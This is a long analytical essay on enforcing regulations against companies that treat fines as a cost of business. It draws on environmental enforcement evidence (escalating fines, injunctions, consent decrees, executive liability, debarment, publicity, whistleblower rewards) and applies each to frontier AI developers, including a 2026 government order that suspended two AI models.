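In the main simulation, all violators in the same industry, region and class of likely harm paid the same fine, whatever their record, and high priority status placed no burden on them. Inspections still depended on that status. With total fines held constant, the share of plants with high priority status rose from 1.4 to 31 percent, and pollution damages rose by 164 percent. Keeping damages constant instead required 519 percent more in fines.

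The first figure is so large partly because the simulation holds total fines fixed, so each additional violator reduces the fine per violator. Under the existing system, the average plant out of compliance paid about $6,500 a quarter. In the simulation, a third of all plants were out of compliance and each paid less than $1,000, which gave them little reason to invest. A real regulator would probably respond to so many violations by collecting more in fines. The 519 percent figure is therefore more useful for policy, although it is also imprecise.

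Both results also depend on differences between plants. In the working paper, damages rose by only 21 percent in the same simulation with identical plants. Low fines are enough for plants that can fix their problems cheaply, and escalation reserves high fines for plants that won't act otherwise. In these data, differences in firms' costs make escalation more valuable, although Raymond's doubt about firms with different, unknown costs was reasonable in theory.

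### Why steeper escalation added little

Blundell and colleagues also modeled doubling the fines for high-priority violators. Damages fell by 3.3 percent, and the effect in the working paper was similarly small.

Higher fines would have done little more to reduce pollution. Only 1.4 percent of plants had the label at any time, and repairs take time and sometimes fail, however high the fine. Most of the remaining pollution was also legal, since plants within their limits still pollute. When the simulation charged every violator for the full extra damage it did, total fines rose to 173 times their existing level, but damages fell by only 14 percent.

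The model also leaves out the decision to violate, which matters most for a company that absorbs penalties. In the model, violations happen by chance, as with the refinery's valve, and a plant in compliance makes no choices. Higher fines can make a violator repair its equipment sooner, but they can't discourage anyone from breaking the rule in the first place. The 164 and 519 percent figures therefore measure how well escalation gets existing violations fixed, not whether it deters a deliberate first offence. The 3.3 percent figure may understate the effect of steeper fines on firms that violate on purpose.

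The plants in the model are also patient, with a discount factor of 0.95 a year. For the most common type of plant, a large investment is as burdensome as a $450,000 fine, an inspection as a $37,400 fine, and each quarter in high priority status as a further $5,600 fine. On these figures, high priority status is worse than compliance by the equivalent of about $25,000 a quarter. A plant that expected to keep that status indefinitely would put the total burden at roughly $2 million, so the investment is well worth making. A plant with a discount factor of 0.3 a year would put it at less than $100,000, and would accept the status rather than invest.

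### One violation may be enough

Under Harrington's model, a first violation goes almost unpunished. In the worked example, moving from group 1 to group 2 costs the firm 18.2, but an inspector catches only one violator in ten, so the threat offsets just 1.6 of the 10 the firm saves by violating. As with China's daily fines, this is a bigger problem for AI developers than for factories. If a developer gained $100 million by skipping a required test, a proportional threat would offset only $16 million of that gain.

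A developer that expects to need only one violation will compare the gain from that violation with the first penalty. A higher penalty for later violations, such as the one in New York's law on frontier developers, therefore can't make up for a first penalty that is too low.

One way to raise the penalty for a first detection is to audit the violator's past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment by Alm and others, in which catching a cheat led to audits of either past or future years. Auditing past years produced more compliance, because people who faced only future audits could cheat until they were caught and then comply for two years. Pollution regulators can rarely do this, since they can't measure last year's emissions after the fact. An AI regulator often could, if developers have to keep their test results and logs. If it found one skipped test, it would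 check every earlier release and fine each omission. Each undetected violation would therefore add to the fine the developer risks, whatever its discount factor. But auditing the past doesn't raise the penalty for a developer that breaks the rule only once.

### When the record starts to count

Frontier developers release major models only a few times a year, so a record of violations builds up slowly. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, skips the required test for each, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught each time. On average, the regulator catches it for the first time after one year and for the second time after two. By then it has released eight untested models and has not yet paid the higher fine for any of them.

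If a violation enters the record only after all appeals are finished, and that takes four years, the developer can release another sixteen models at the first-offence rate. The violation should therefore enter the record when the regulator issues its finding. If a court later rejects that finding, the regulator can refund the extra penalty with interest so that the company is not charged unfairly.

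Escalation fits duties that come up often, such as reporting incidents, keeping logs and maintaining security. A developer that files a report late has many more reports to file, and the regulator can respond immediately by inspecting it more often. Harrington's reasoning applies fairly well to these duties because the company repeatedly has to decide whether to comply.

### Starting again with a clean record

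EPA attaches its label to a plant, and a refinery can't easily escape the label by moving or changing its identity. An AI developer could try to shed its record by releasing its next model through a new subsidiary, which costs a large company very little to set up, or by arguing that the record belongs to a model it has since withdrawn. In the worked example, a firm in group 2 would pay up to 18.2 for a clean record, nearly twice the cost of complying for one period.

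Companies already restructure in similar ways. Chinese firms facing daily fines moved production to affiliates elsewhere, and DuPont put its Teflon business into a separate company. The violation record therefore has to cover the whole corporate group, and to follow the model's weights and the team that built it if another company takes them over. But a group with twenty models will collect more minor violations than a start-up with one, even if the group is more careful. The regulator could count violations as a share of the duties a company had to meet, and ignore the share when a single violation is serious enough.

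It also matters who decides that a company is a repeat violator. Calel and colleagues point out that fixed fines give large, profitable companies less chance than escalating fines do to use their relationships with regulators to obtain smaller penalties. Because there are only a few frontier developers, officials would know every company they might label a repeat violator, and each company would have strong reasons to lobby against the label. Applying the label automatically, after a set number of violations or one serious violation, would leave less to argue about, though a company could still contest each finding of a violation.

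## Orders to stop, compared with fines

A company facing a fine, even an escalating one, can compare the expected penalty with the gain and decide to pay. An order to stop is meant to remove that option. If a judge orders a developer to switch off its generators, the developer cannot lawfully keep them running by paying. The order still depends on punishment for anyone who defies it, so a rich company could in principle absorb that too. But a court can make defiance far more expensive than the original violation, sometimes within days.

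### Prices and prohibitions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) defines a price as money a person must pay to do something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something the law forbids. A $50 parking fee is a price, while a $50 fine for blocking a fire station's entrance is a sanction. A company that absorbs a fine treats a sanction as a price.

Prices work well when the regulator can measure the harm and firms' compliance costs vary. Suppose a tonne of a pollutant does $100 of damage, and one plant can avoid emitting a tonne for $20 and another for $200. If the regulator charges $100 a tonne, the first plant cleans up and the second pays. A ban would make the second plant spend $200 to prevent $100 of damage. The charge gives the better result even if the regulator doesn't know either plant's costs.

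To set a prohibition, the regulator needs to know what to prohibit, but it doesn't need to be very precise about the size of the sanction. Suppose a required safety test costs a developer $10 million and skipping it carries an expected penalty of $30 million. The developer would still run the test if the penalty were half as large. If the regulator instead charged for each omitted hour of testing, any error in the charge would change how much testing the developer did. Living Economics, summarising Cooter, concedes that some people will discount a sanction by the chance of being caught, but expects most to obey a reasonable standard. That expectation is of little help here, because companies that absorb penalties are the exceptions.

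A prohibition is also better when the regulator doesn't know how much a developer would gain from a violation. If skipping a required test could be worth anything from $10 million to $500 million, even a certain fine of $100 million deters only developers who would gain less than that. A court-enforceable order also stops those who would gain more. If the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, regulators can neither calculate the right fine nor collect it.

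*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways to protect a victim's right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the right away must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without consent if they pay a value set by a court. When a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, a property rule gives them an injunction and a liability rule gives them damages. Calabresi and Melamed see a good case for damages when there are 10,000 neighbours, because a few of them could demand a very high price and block a factory that is worth more than the harm it does.

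Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law doesn't simply charge thieves the value of what they take, even if it catches every one. Thieves could then take whatever they liked by paying the value a court set, which would turn every property rule into a liability rule. The law adds an extra penalty to prevent this. A company that absorbs a fine makes the same conversion, because it treats a ban on untested releases as a price for making them. For some rights, Calabresi and Melamed would forbid even a voluntary sale. One reason they give is that future generations might inherit a hazard they can't reverse. That reasoning fits rules against AI catastrophes, since many of the people at risk could never take part in the bargain.

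### Permission before building

A permit requirement is the kind of prohibition that applies earliest. Under the Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before it builds a major new source of air pollution. It has to show by modelling that the plant won't make the surrounding air violate national standards, and accept emission limits based on the best available controls. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asks a court to halt xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, says that under the state's rules, getting a permit later doesn't excuse building without one.

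Requiring a permit removes a company's incentive to delay. A company that faces only a fine can operate while the government investigates and sues, so it benefits from prolonging the litigation. If it needs a permit to operate, it loses money until the regulator decides.

Requiring approval before release also delays harmless projects. Suppose 100 model releases each wait two months for approval, at a cost of $5 million a month, and the regulator blocks the only dangerous one. The waiting costs $1 billion in total, so it is worthwhile only if the blocked release would have done more harm than that. If competition makes each month worth $200 million to a developer, the companies' total cost rises to $40 billion. But much of that is the value of a lead that one company would gain at another's expense, and no company loses its lead if they all wait.

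A company can build without a required permit and pay the fine, as it would for any other violation, unless someone obtains an order to stop it.

### Orders from the regulator

EPA has to sue if a company ignores one of its compliance orders, which may help explain why such orders had no detectable effect on the paper mills. A company must also be able to seek court review before EPA enforces an order, according to a ruling listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Key Historical Court Decisions Shaping EPA's Program Under the Clean Air Act*.

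Emergency powers are faster. Under Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, EPA can ask a court to halt a source of pollution at once if it presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment. If going to court would take too long, EPA can issue its own order, which expires after 60 days unless the agency sues before then. Before doing either, it must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. In May 2021 EPA used this power to halt the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with droplets of oil.

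Section 303 requires EPA to show danger rather than a violation, so the agency can act against a plant that has complied with every rule. A similar power would be useful for AI, where a developer might pass all the required tests and then discover that its model can do something nobody had thought to test for.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

An American court that has found a violation normally applies a four-part test before it issues a permanent injunction. The plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. The Supreme Court stated the test in this form in a 2006 patent case, *eBay v. MercExchange*. To get a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm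 in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order.

Three environmental cases show how much a court's decision to order a stop depends on the statute and the harm. *TVA v. Hill* (1978) concerned a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened the snail darter, a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. The Supreme Court stopped the dam, holding that Congress had already given endangered species priority, so judges could not weigh the fish against the money spent. Congress exempted the dam the next year, and its builders finished it.

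The Supreme Court was more flexible in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). The US Navy was bombing targets around Vieques, an island in Puerto Rico, as training, and some bombs fell into the sea. This required a water-pollution permit, which the Navy didn't have. The trial judge found no damage to water quality, told the Navy to apply for a permit, and let the training continue. The Supreme Court held that he could do this, because a violation doesn't automatically lead to an injunction unless Congress has clearly removed the judge's discretion.

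*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) was about naval sonar that environmental groups said injured whales off California. Lower courts had restricted the sonar partly because irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court ruled that the harm had to be likely, and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the whales in any case.

A developer that skipped a safety test but had not yet hurt anyone would be in much the same position as the Navy at Vieques. *Winter* adds the requirement that irreparable harm be likely. A 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, but the disaster is not likely in the ordinary sense. Justice Ginsburg noted in dissent that courts had sometimes used a sliding scale, accepting less certain harm where the violation was clearer. A legislature that wants courts to halt untested models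 would do better to say so in the statute, as Congress did for endangered species.

Courts also normally require private plaintiffs, but not the federal government, to post security for a preliminary injunction. The security compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. If a data centre earns $50 million a month and the case takes a year, full security would be $600 million. Judges can reduce or waive the security, and the NAACP asked for a waiver.

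### Defying a court order

If a company disobeys an order to stop, a judge can fine it for contempt and make the fine grow until it obeys. Contempt fines also have an advantage over ordinary penalties against rich firms, because the judge must consider the defendant's resources. The Supreme Court set that requirement in a 1947 case against the United Mine Workers. It also held that if the fine is meant to force compliance, the judge must consider whether it will probably work.

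In 1988, a judge imposed escalating fines on Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a settlement on housing desegregation. The fine was $100 for the first day and doubled every day. On that schedule, the fourteenth day costs $819,200. The city council gave in as the fine approached $1 million a day, the limit set by an appeals court. Without the limit, the twenty-first day would have cost more than $100 million, enough to matter to any AI developer.

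Contempt fines can also be smaller than the amount given by the minimum-fine formula, because the judge already knows about the conduct and can collect quickly. The data centre that earns $50 million a month makes about $1.7 million a day, so a contempt fine of $2 million a day is enough to make running it unprofitable. The ordinary fine needed to deter the same company was at least $351 million.

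That advantage disappears if the company can hide its disobedience, for example by using a banned model internally. Large contempt fines can also be slow to impose because they may require a jury trial. In 1994 the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines against a miners' union because the judge had imposed them without one. An appeal court may also suspend the injunction. Even an injunction that stands leaves the company with whatever it earned before the order, so removing that gain requires a fine as well.

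### Coal plants under New Source Review

The best evidence on court-ordered work comes from American coal plants. Under a system called New Source Review, the Clean Air Act set strict limits for new plants but exempted existing ones until their owners modified them significantly. Many utilities rebuilt old plants without applying for permits, calling the work routine maintenance. The government began suing them in November 1999, and within about a year it had named 46 plants.

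EPA had hardly enforced the rule against power plants before 1998, when it signalled a tougher approach. Utilities then expected lawsuits, but nobody knew which plants EPA would choose. In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007) estimated each plant's chance of being sued from factors including its earlier emissions, investment, age and size. They followed monthly sulphur dioxide emissions at the oldest and dirtiest plants.

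In the months before the lawsuits, plants at greater risk of being sued cut their emissions more. A 28-percentage-point higher chance of being sued was associated with a 10 percent fall in emissions. A plant that was almost certain to be sued cut its emissions by about a third, while the typical plant had only a 7 percent chance and changed little. After the lawsuits, the sued plants emitted 18 percent less than before the threat. Keohane and colleagues found no effect of the threat when they reran the analysis as if it had come in 1997, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

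The maximum fine for a violation was $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. The equipment a court could order would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the order was probably the larger threat, although the study can't separate the two effects. The utilities mostly bought coal with less sulphur and seem to have generated less at the threatened plants. This made a lawsuit less likely, but they still lacked the permits the rule required. An AI developer expecting a crackdown might similarly improve whatever the regulator seemed to be looking at.

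A lawsuit may also affect firms outside the case. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that other firms in the same industry released fewer chemicals after high-profile environmental suits.

Most of the utilities eventually signed consent decrees. American Electric Power, one of the first to be sued, settled in October 2007. Its decree required it to pay a $15 million penalty, spend $60 million on environmental projects, and spend about $4.6 billion on pollution controls, which is about 300 times the penalty.

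The penalty alone would have been easy to absorb. If the company should have spent the $4.6 billion in 1999 but spent it in 2007, the delay was worth about $2.1 billion in 1999 dollars, at a discount rate of 8 percent a year. The penalty, paid eight years late, was worth only about $8 million in 1999 dollars. These figures are rough, since the spending was spread over many years and other pollution rules might have required some of the equipment anyway. Even so, the decree ended the alleged violations without taking back much of what the company had gained from them.

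*The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (Krumholz, 2019) compares generating units that came under a decree with similar units in the same state, to test whether the decrees achieved anything that wouldn't have happened anyway. About a third of the country's coal fleet eventually came under a decree. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides fell by 15 to 20 percent after a settlement, while electricity output hardly changed. The decrees typically stopped utilities from selling the pollution allowances they no longer needed, so other plants couldn't use them to pollute more.

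The lawsuits by themselves had no such effect. In the years between suit and settlement, typically six, sued plants polluted about as much as comparable plants that hadn't been sued. This appears to conflict with the 18 percent fall in Keohane and colleagues' study, but their data end in 2000, and the plants that weren't sued may also have cut their emissions for fear of being sued. Politics added to the delay when two tentative settlements from 2000 fell through after George W. Bush won the presidency and EPA became friendlier to business.

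Krumholz also found signs that electricity customers paid much of the cost through higher prices. A scrubber removes the same amount of sulphur whoever pays for it, but a utility that can pass on the cost has less reason to resist an order than an AI developer whose customers can switch to a rival.

### When a settlement sets a price

Consent decrees often fix a penalty in advance for each breach, such as a daily charge for installing a scrubber late. The government then doesn't have to argue about the amount, and the company can expect that it will almost certainly have to pay soon after a breach. If the penalty is too low, though, the company can pay it and keep violating the decree, as it would have done with fines for breaking the original rule.

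In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled EPA accusations that they had cheated on emissions tests. They paid $83.4 million in penalties as part of a package worth about $1 billion, most of it for cleaner engines, and had to meet the 2004 emission standards by October 2002. Caterpillar's new engine wasn't ready by then, so the company paid a penalty on each non-complying engine it sold until the new one was ready. That may have been reasonable for trucks, since the extra pollution from each engine was measurable, but it would be a poor arrangement for a developer that had promised not to release a model before testing it.

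The Mercatus Center argues that regulators escape the checks on ordinary regulation when they sue the major firms in an industry and write new rules into the settlements. This objection is stronger for frontier AI than for coal, because settlements with three or four developers could set the rules for nearly the whole industry.

### Two models withdrawn in an evening

On 12 June 2026 the US government effectively took two AI models off the market in under five hours. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The company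 couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison (2026) was sending Fable a test message every minute, and his published log shows that he lost access at 9:59 pm.

The letter was not a penalty, and the government had not shown that Anthropic had broken any rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on powers to control technologies essential to national security and exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Officials were reportedly worried that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could give users access to its hacking abilities. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

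No fine could have worked that fast. Anthropic had an obvious reason to comply, since each wilful violation of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and Fable had very many users. But Anthropic also says it supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe models, so its quick compliance is weak evidence of how a company that preferred to fight would respond.

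The order seems to have influenced other developers too. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI limited its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. At a hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said companies now knew that his agency had tools to use against those that didn't follow the process. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the process is voluntary only in name.

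Whether the order was justified is much less clear. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Kessler said the government had assessed the risk itself, but it gave the company no detailed reasons at the time. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, and said they didn't need to. When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

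The legal basis was also new. For years the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Anthropic could hardly have predicted the order from the published rules. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

The order's motive also drew suspicion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government hadn't explained why it singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the order continued the government's quarrel with the company. Neither article offers proof, but such suspicions are hard to dispel when the reasons are secret. A regulator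 that can halt a product without giving reasons can use the same power against a company it dislikes.

An order issued by mistake can cost a firm as much as a large fine. If the two models earned $20 million a day, 18 days without them would have cost Anthropic $360 million. If the chance that the danger was real was 10 percent, a halt that expensive is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least $3.6 billion of harm in that case. A halt ten times as long would have to prevent ten times as much harm, so emergency orders should expire quickly unless the government can persuade a court to extend them. The EU has taken a more formal approach by writing a power to restrict or recall models into its AI Act.

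A government can refund a mistaken fine with interest, but it can't give back the weeks a firm loses to a mistaken order to stop. It could compensate the firm for them, following a rule that Calabresi and Melamed describe for pollution, in which neighbours may shut a factory but must compensate its owner. If the government had to pay $360 million for a mistaken halt, officials would order fewer of them, but they might also hesitate when the danger was real.

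## Penalties on executives, lost contracts and publicity

An order to stop makes a company lose time, which money can't recover. Money can't easily undo some other sanctions either. For example, a company can't serve a manager's prison sentence or pay a government department to become its customer again. But it can still weigh such losses against the gain from breaking a rule, and it can often shift them onto someone else.

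### Holding managers responsible

A fine on a company comes out of its shareholders' money. The manager who chose to break the rule may lose nothing, and may already have collected a bonus for the early launch. Prosecutors can charge the manager personally, but they normally have to prove what the manager knew. Shapira and Zingales point out that in large companies, knowledge of misconduct tends to stay at the lower levels while credit for success goes to the top. Senior scientists, engineers and lawyers signed many of the DuPont documents, but none of them shows a director or chief executive taking an active part.

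American law partly solves this with the responsible corporate officer doctrine. For certain offences against public health and safety, a court can convict an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so, even if the officer didn't take part in it or know about it. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250, but accepted that an officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

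Later punishments have been harsher. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg producer to three months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act both list responsible corporate officers among the people the government can prosecute. The most serious offences under both acts require proof of knowledge, but the Clean Water Act also makes a negligent violation a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison.

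Under such a rule, managers gain much less by avoiding bad news. The main objection is that the rule can punish people for their colleagues' offences. Careful people might turn down jobs in safety, and a company might give the title of safety officer to someone with no power to delay a launch. The duty should therefore fall on whoever can stop a release, usually the chief executive.

Lying to a regulator is a separate crime. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement to a federal agency about something important can get up to five years in prison, even if the lie caused no harm. This suits AI rules because the regulator depends heavily on what developers report. But an executive who signs a false report without knowing it is false has not committed this crime, and a vague report may contain nothing clearly false. The regulator therefore has to ask specific questions, such as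 which tests the company ran on which version of a model, and require a named executive to check the answers.

### Who was convicted over Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which relied on software that recognised official tests, led to an unusually large number of prosecutions. The main convictions are these:

| Role | Court | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen engineer | Detroit, 2017 | 3 years 4 months in prison |
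| Manager of Volkswagen's US environmental office | Detroit, 2017 | 7 years in prison |
| Chief executive of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary | Munich, 2023 | 1 year 9 months, suspended |
| Head of engine development at Audi | Munich, 2023 | 2 years, suspended |
| Audi engineer | Munich, 2023 | 1 year 9 months, suspended |
| Head of diesel-engine development | Braunschweig, 2025 | 4 years 6 months in prison |
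| Head of drive electronics | Braunschweig, 2025 | 2 years 7 months in prison |
| Member of the Volkswagen brand's development board | Braunschweig, 2025 | 1 year 3 months, suspended |
| Department head | Braunschweig, 2025 | 1 year 10 months, suspended |

The Braunschweig trial took almost four years (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). The verdicts were the court's first against senior staff of the main Volkswagen brand (Claims Journal, 2025). The defence has appealed, so they are not final.

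No court has convicted Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, who denies responsibility. The Braunschweig court suspended his case because of his health. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany doesn't normally extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU.

Cases against another 31 defendants were still open in Braunschweig in May 2025, according to Daily Sabah. Two more trials began in November 2026. In the first, three former managers are accused of helping to develop the software or failing to stop its development (Knauth, 2026, *Zwei neue Prozesse zum Dieselskandal bei Volkswagen*). The second, against six former managers and employees, has hearings scheduled until December 2028 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*), more than thirteen years after the scandal broke.

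The number of prosecutions does not show whether they deter anyone. Researchers would have to compare managers who faced a greater threat of prosecution with similar managers who faced a smaller one. In his 2007 review, Shimshack found that the literature suggested, but did not prove, that criminal actions and administrative fines affect compliance differently.

Delay weakens the threat of punishment for an executive, just as it does for a company. Suppose an executive would earn a $2 million bonus by launching a model early without a required test, and sees a 5 percent chance of going to prison ten years later. If the executive discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the threat will deter the launch only if prison seems at least as bad as losing $104 million. If the chance of prison is 20 percent and it would come after two years, that figure falls to $12 million. Many executives would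 probably give up the bonus to avoid the second risk, but fewer would to avoid the first.

### Insurance and indemnification

A company can often protect its managers from the financial part of a personal penalty. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse a manager's criminal fine if the manager acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. The company can also pay the manager's lawyers during the case. Many companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which usually excludes deliberate fraud, but often only after a final judgment. This gives managers a reason to settle first.

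In 2021, Volkswagen settled its own claims against former executives over the scandal. According to The D&O Diary (2021), Winterkorn agreed to pay €11.2 million, the former Audi chief Rupert Stadler €4.1 million, and two other executives €2.5 million between them. The insurers agreed to pay €270 million, or 94 percent of the total. Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) put the damage attributed to Stadler alone at about €300 million.

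The settlement is now in doubt because Volkswagen's shareholders were not allowed to ask about the two men's assets before voting on it. Insurance Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) reported that Germany's highest civil court sent part of the case back to a lower court for this reason. ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reported that the Celle court ruled the shareholders' approval invalid in October 2026.

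Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. Shapira and Zingales favour strengthening this duty, which requires directors to set up a system for monitoring compliance and to act on its warnings. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents in such a case. But insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to see company records. Shareholders also have little reason to sue over a violation that made them money.

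A legislature could limit this protection by forbidding companies to reimburse executives for certain fines or insure them against those fines. It could also require companies to hold back part of an executive's bonus for several years and cancel it if a serious violation is discovered. A company might respond by raising salaries, but it would have to do so before knowing whether anyone would be caught.

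### Losing government contracts

Under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, a company convicted of certain pollution crimes is automatically barred from federal contracts for work at the plant where the crime occurred. The bar lasts until EPA certifies that the company has corrected the problem. Agencies can also suspend or debar a company they consider irresponsible, sometimes without a conviction, and can extend the exclusion to its affiliates. Debarment normally lasts up to three years. Its legal purpose is to protect the government from bad suppliers, so an agency isn't supposed to use it as an extra punishment.

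EPA used these powers against BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the 2010 explosion and oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that killed 11 workers. In November 2012, BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and to pay $4 billion. Two weeks later, EPA suspended the company from new federal contracts, including leases to drill in federal waters, citing a "lack of business integrity". BP kept its existing contracts. It sued, with the British government's support. In March 2014, EPA lifted the suspension after BP agreed to follow ethics and safety requirements for five years and let an independent auditor check its compliance. Within a week, BP made the highest bids for 24 Gulf leases.

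The suspension gave BP a reason to accept outside supervision, much as the prospect of leaving group 2 gives firms a reason to comply in Harrington's model. But it came 31 months after the explosion, and there seems to be no study of whether it made BP or other oil companies safer.

The cost of exclusion depends on how much a company sells to the government. If a developer makes $75 million a year in profit from federal contracts, losing them all for 16 months would cost it $100 million. With a one-in-four chance of exclusion, the expected cost would be $25 million, which the developer could absorb as it would a fine. The threat is stronger if private customers, such as banks or hospitals, might follow the government's lead.

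A government that depends on a supplier is less likely to exclude it. Both pollution laws let the president exempt a contract when that is in the "paramount interest" of the United States. In 2009, American prosecutors let a Pfizer subsidiary plead guilty over the illegal marketing of a painkiller, because convicting Pfizer would have barred it from public health programmes. CNN reported the next year that the subsidiary was a shell company, and that prosecutors had feared that exclusion would destroy Pfizer and disrupt patients' supply of medicines.

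The same problem could arise with AI, since the US military already relies on xAI's model Grok. The Department of War's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk shows that a government may be willing to shut out a leading developer, but the label arose from a dispute between the two and was not a penalty for breaking a safety law. The threat of exclusion would be more credible if agencies kept a second supplier ready and excluded firms only from new contracts. Exclusion should also cover the whole corporate group, so that a company can't avoid it by having a shell company plead guilty in its place.

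### Bad publicity

If customers, staff or investors turn against a company that breaks the law, it may lose more than the fine. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) tested this in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, using 478 violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 2000. They estimated how much value each company lost on the stock market after the news, adjusting for movements in the wider market, and compared that loss with its fines, damages and cleanup costs. If a company loses $110 million in value and these costs total $100 million, the remaining $10 million is an estimate of the damage to its reputation.

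The falls in value were about the same size as the legal costs, so there was little sign of added reputational loss. But in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that reputational losses from financial fraud were more than seven times the legal penalties. A likely reason is that fraud hurts people who do business with the company, such as investors, and they can take their money elsewhere. Pollution mostly hurts neighbours, who may not be customers.

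*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found a much larger effect of publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with large safety fines, usually those of at least $40,000. Johnson compared what happened around workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff, which had presumably committed similar violations. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

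Karpoff and colleagues measured what publicity cost the violator, while Johnson measured how other employers behaved. Nearby employers can learn from a press release that inspectors are active, even if the publicity costs the violator nothing. The victims also differed, because those in Johnson's study were workers, who can leave a dangerous employer, demand higher pay or complain to a union. Johnson found signs that employers were worried about how workers would respond.

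Managers may also respond to a fall in the share price, whatever caused it. Shimshack cites work by Konar and Cohen, who found that companies whose shares fell after news of their toxic emissions later cut those emissions. But if the shares fell because investors expected fines and lawsuits, the cuts were partly a response to the law.

Individual executives can escape bad publicity if it comes late enough. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage from 1984 to 2015 for the senior DuPont managers named in the documents they had read. Only the former chief medical officer appeared in coverage of the pollution. Of the company's 29 directors in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the press took a serious interest.

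Publicising a violation would do little to warn other frontier AI developers, since they would hear about any serious case anyway. Publicity might matter more to AI researchers, who are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. Customers would probably care about a violation that exposed their own data, but less about a skipped test whose risk falls mainly on strangers. A regulator should be careful about publicising unproven accusations, because a later correction may not repair the damage.

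### Paying insiders to talk

These sanctions pose little risk to a company that conceals its violation well. Its employees may know what it has done, but they risk their careers by reporting it. One DuPont employee later said, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." Shapira and Zingales argue that internal complaints work when the company loses money from a problem, such as theft by staff, but not when the company profits from the problem. They propose paying people who take evidence of pollution outside the company, and conjecture that one of DuPont's employees would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars.

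One model for rewarding informants is the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep at least 15 percent of the proceeds. Another is the American system for securities fraud, in which the regulator brings the case and pays the informant. Shapira and Zingales prefer private suits where the regulator may be too close to the industry. The Clean Air Act already allows rewards for information, but only up to $10,000.

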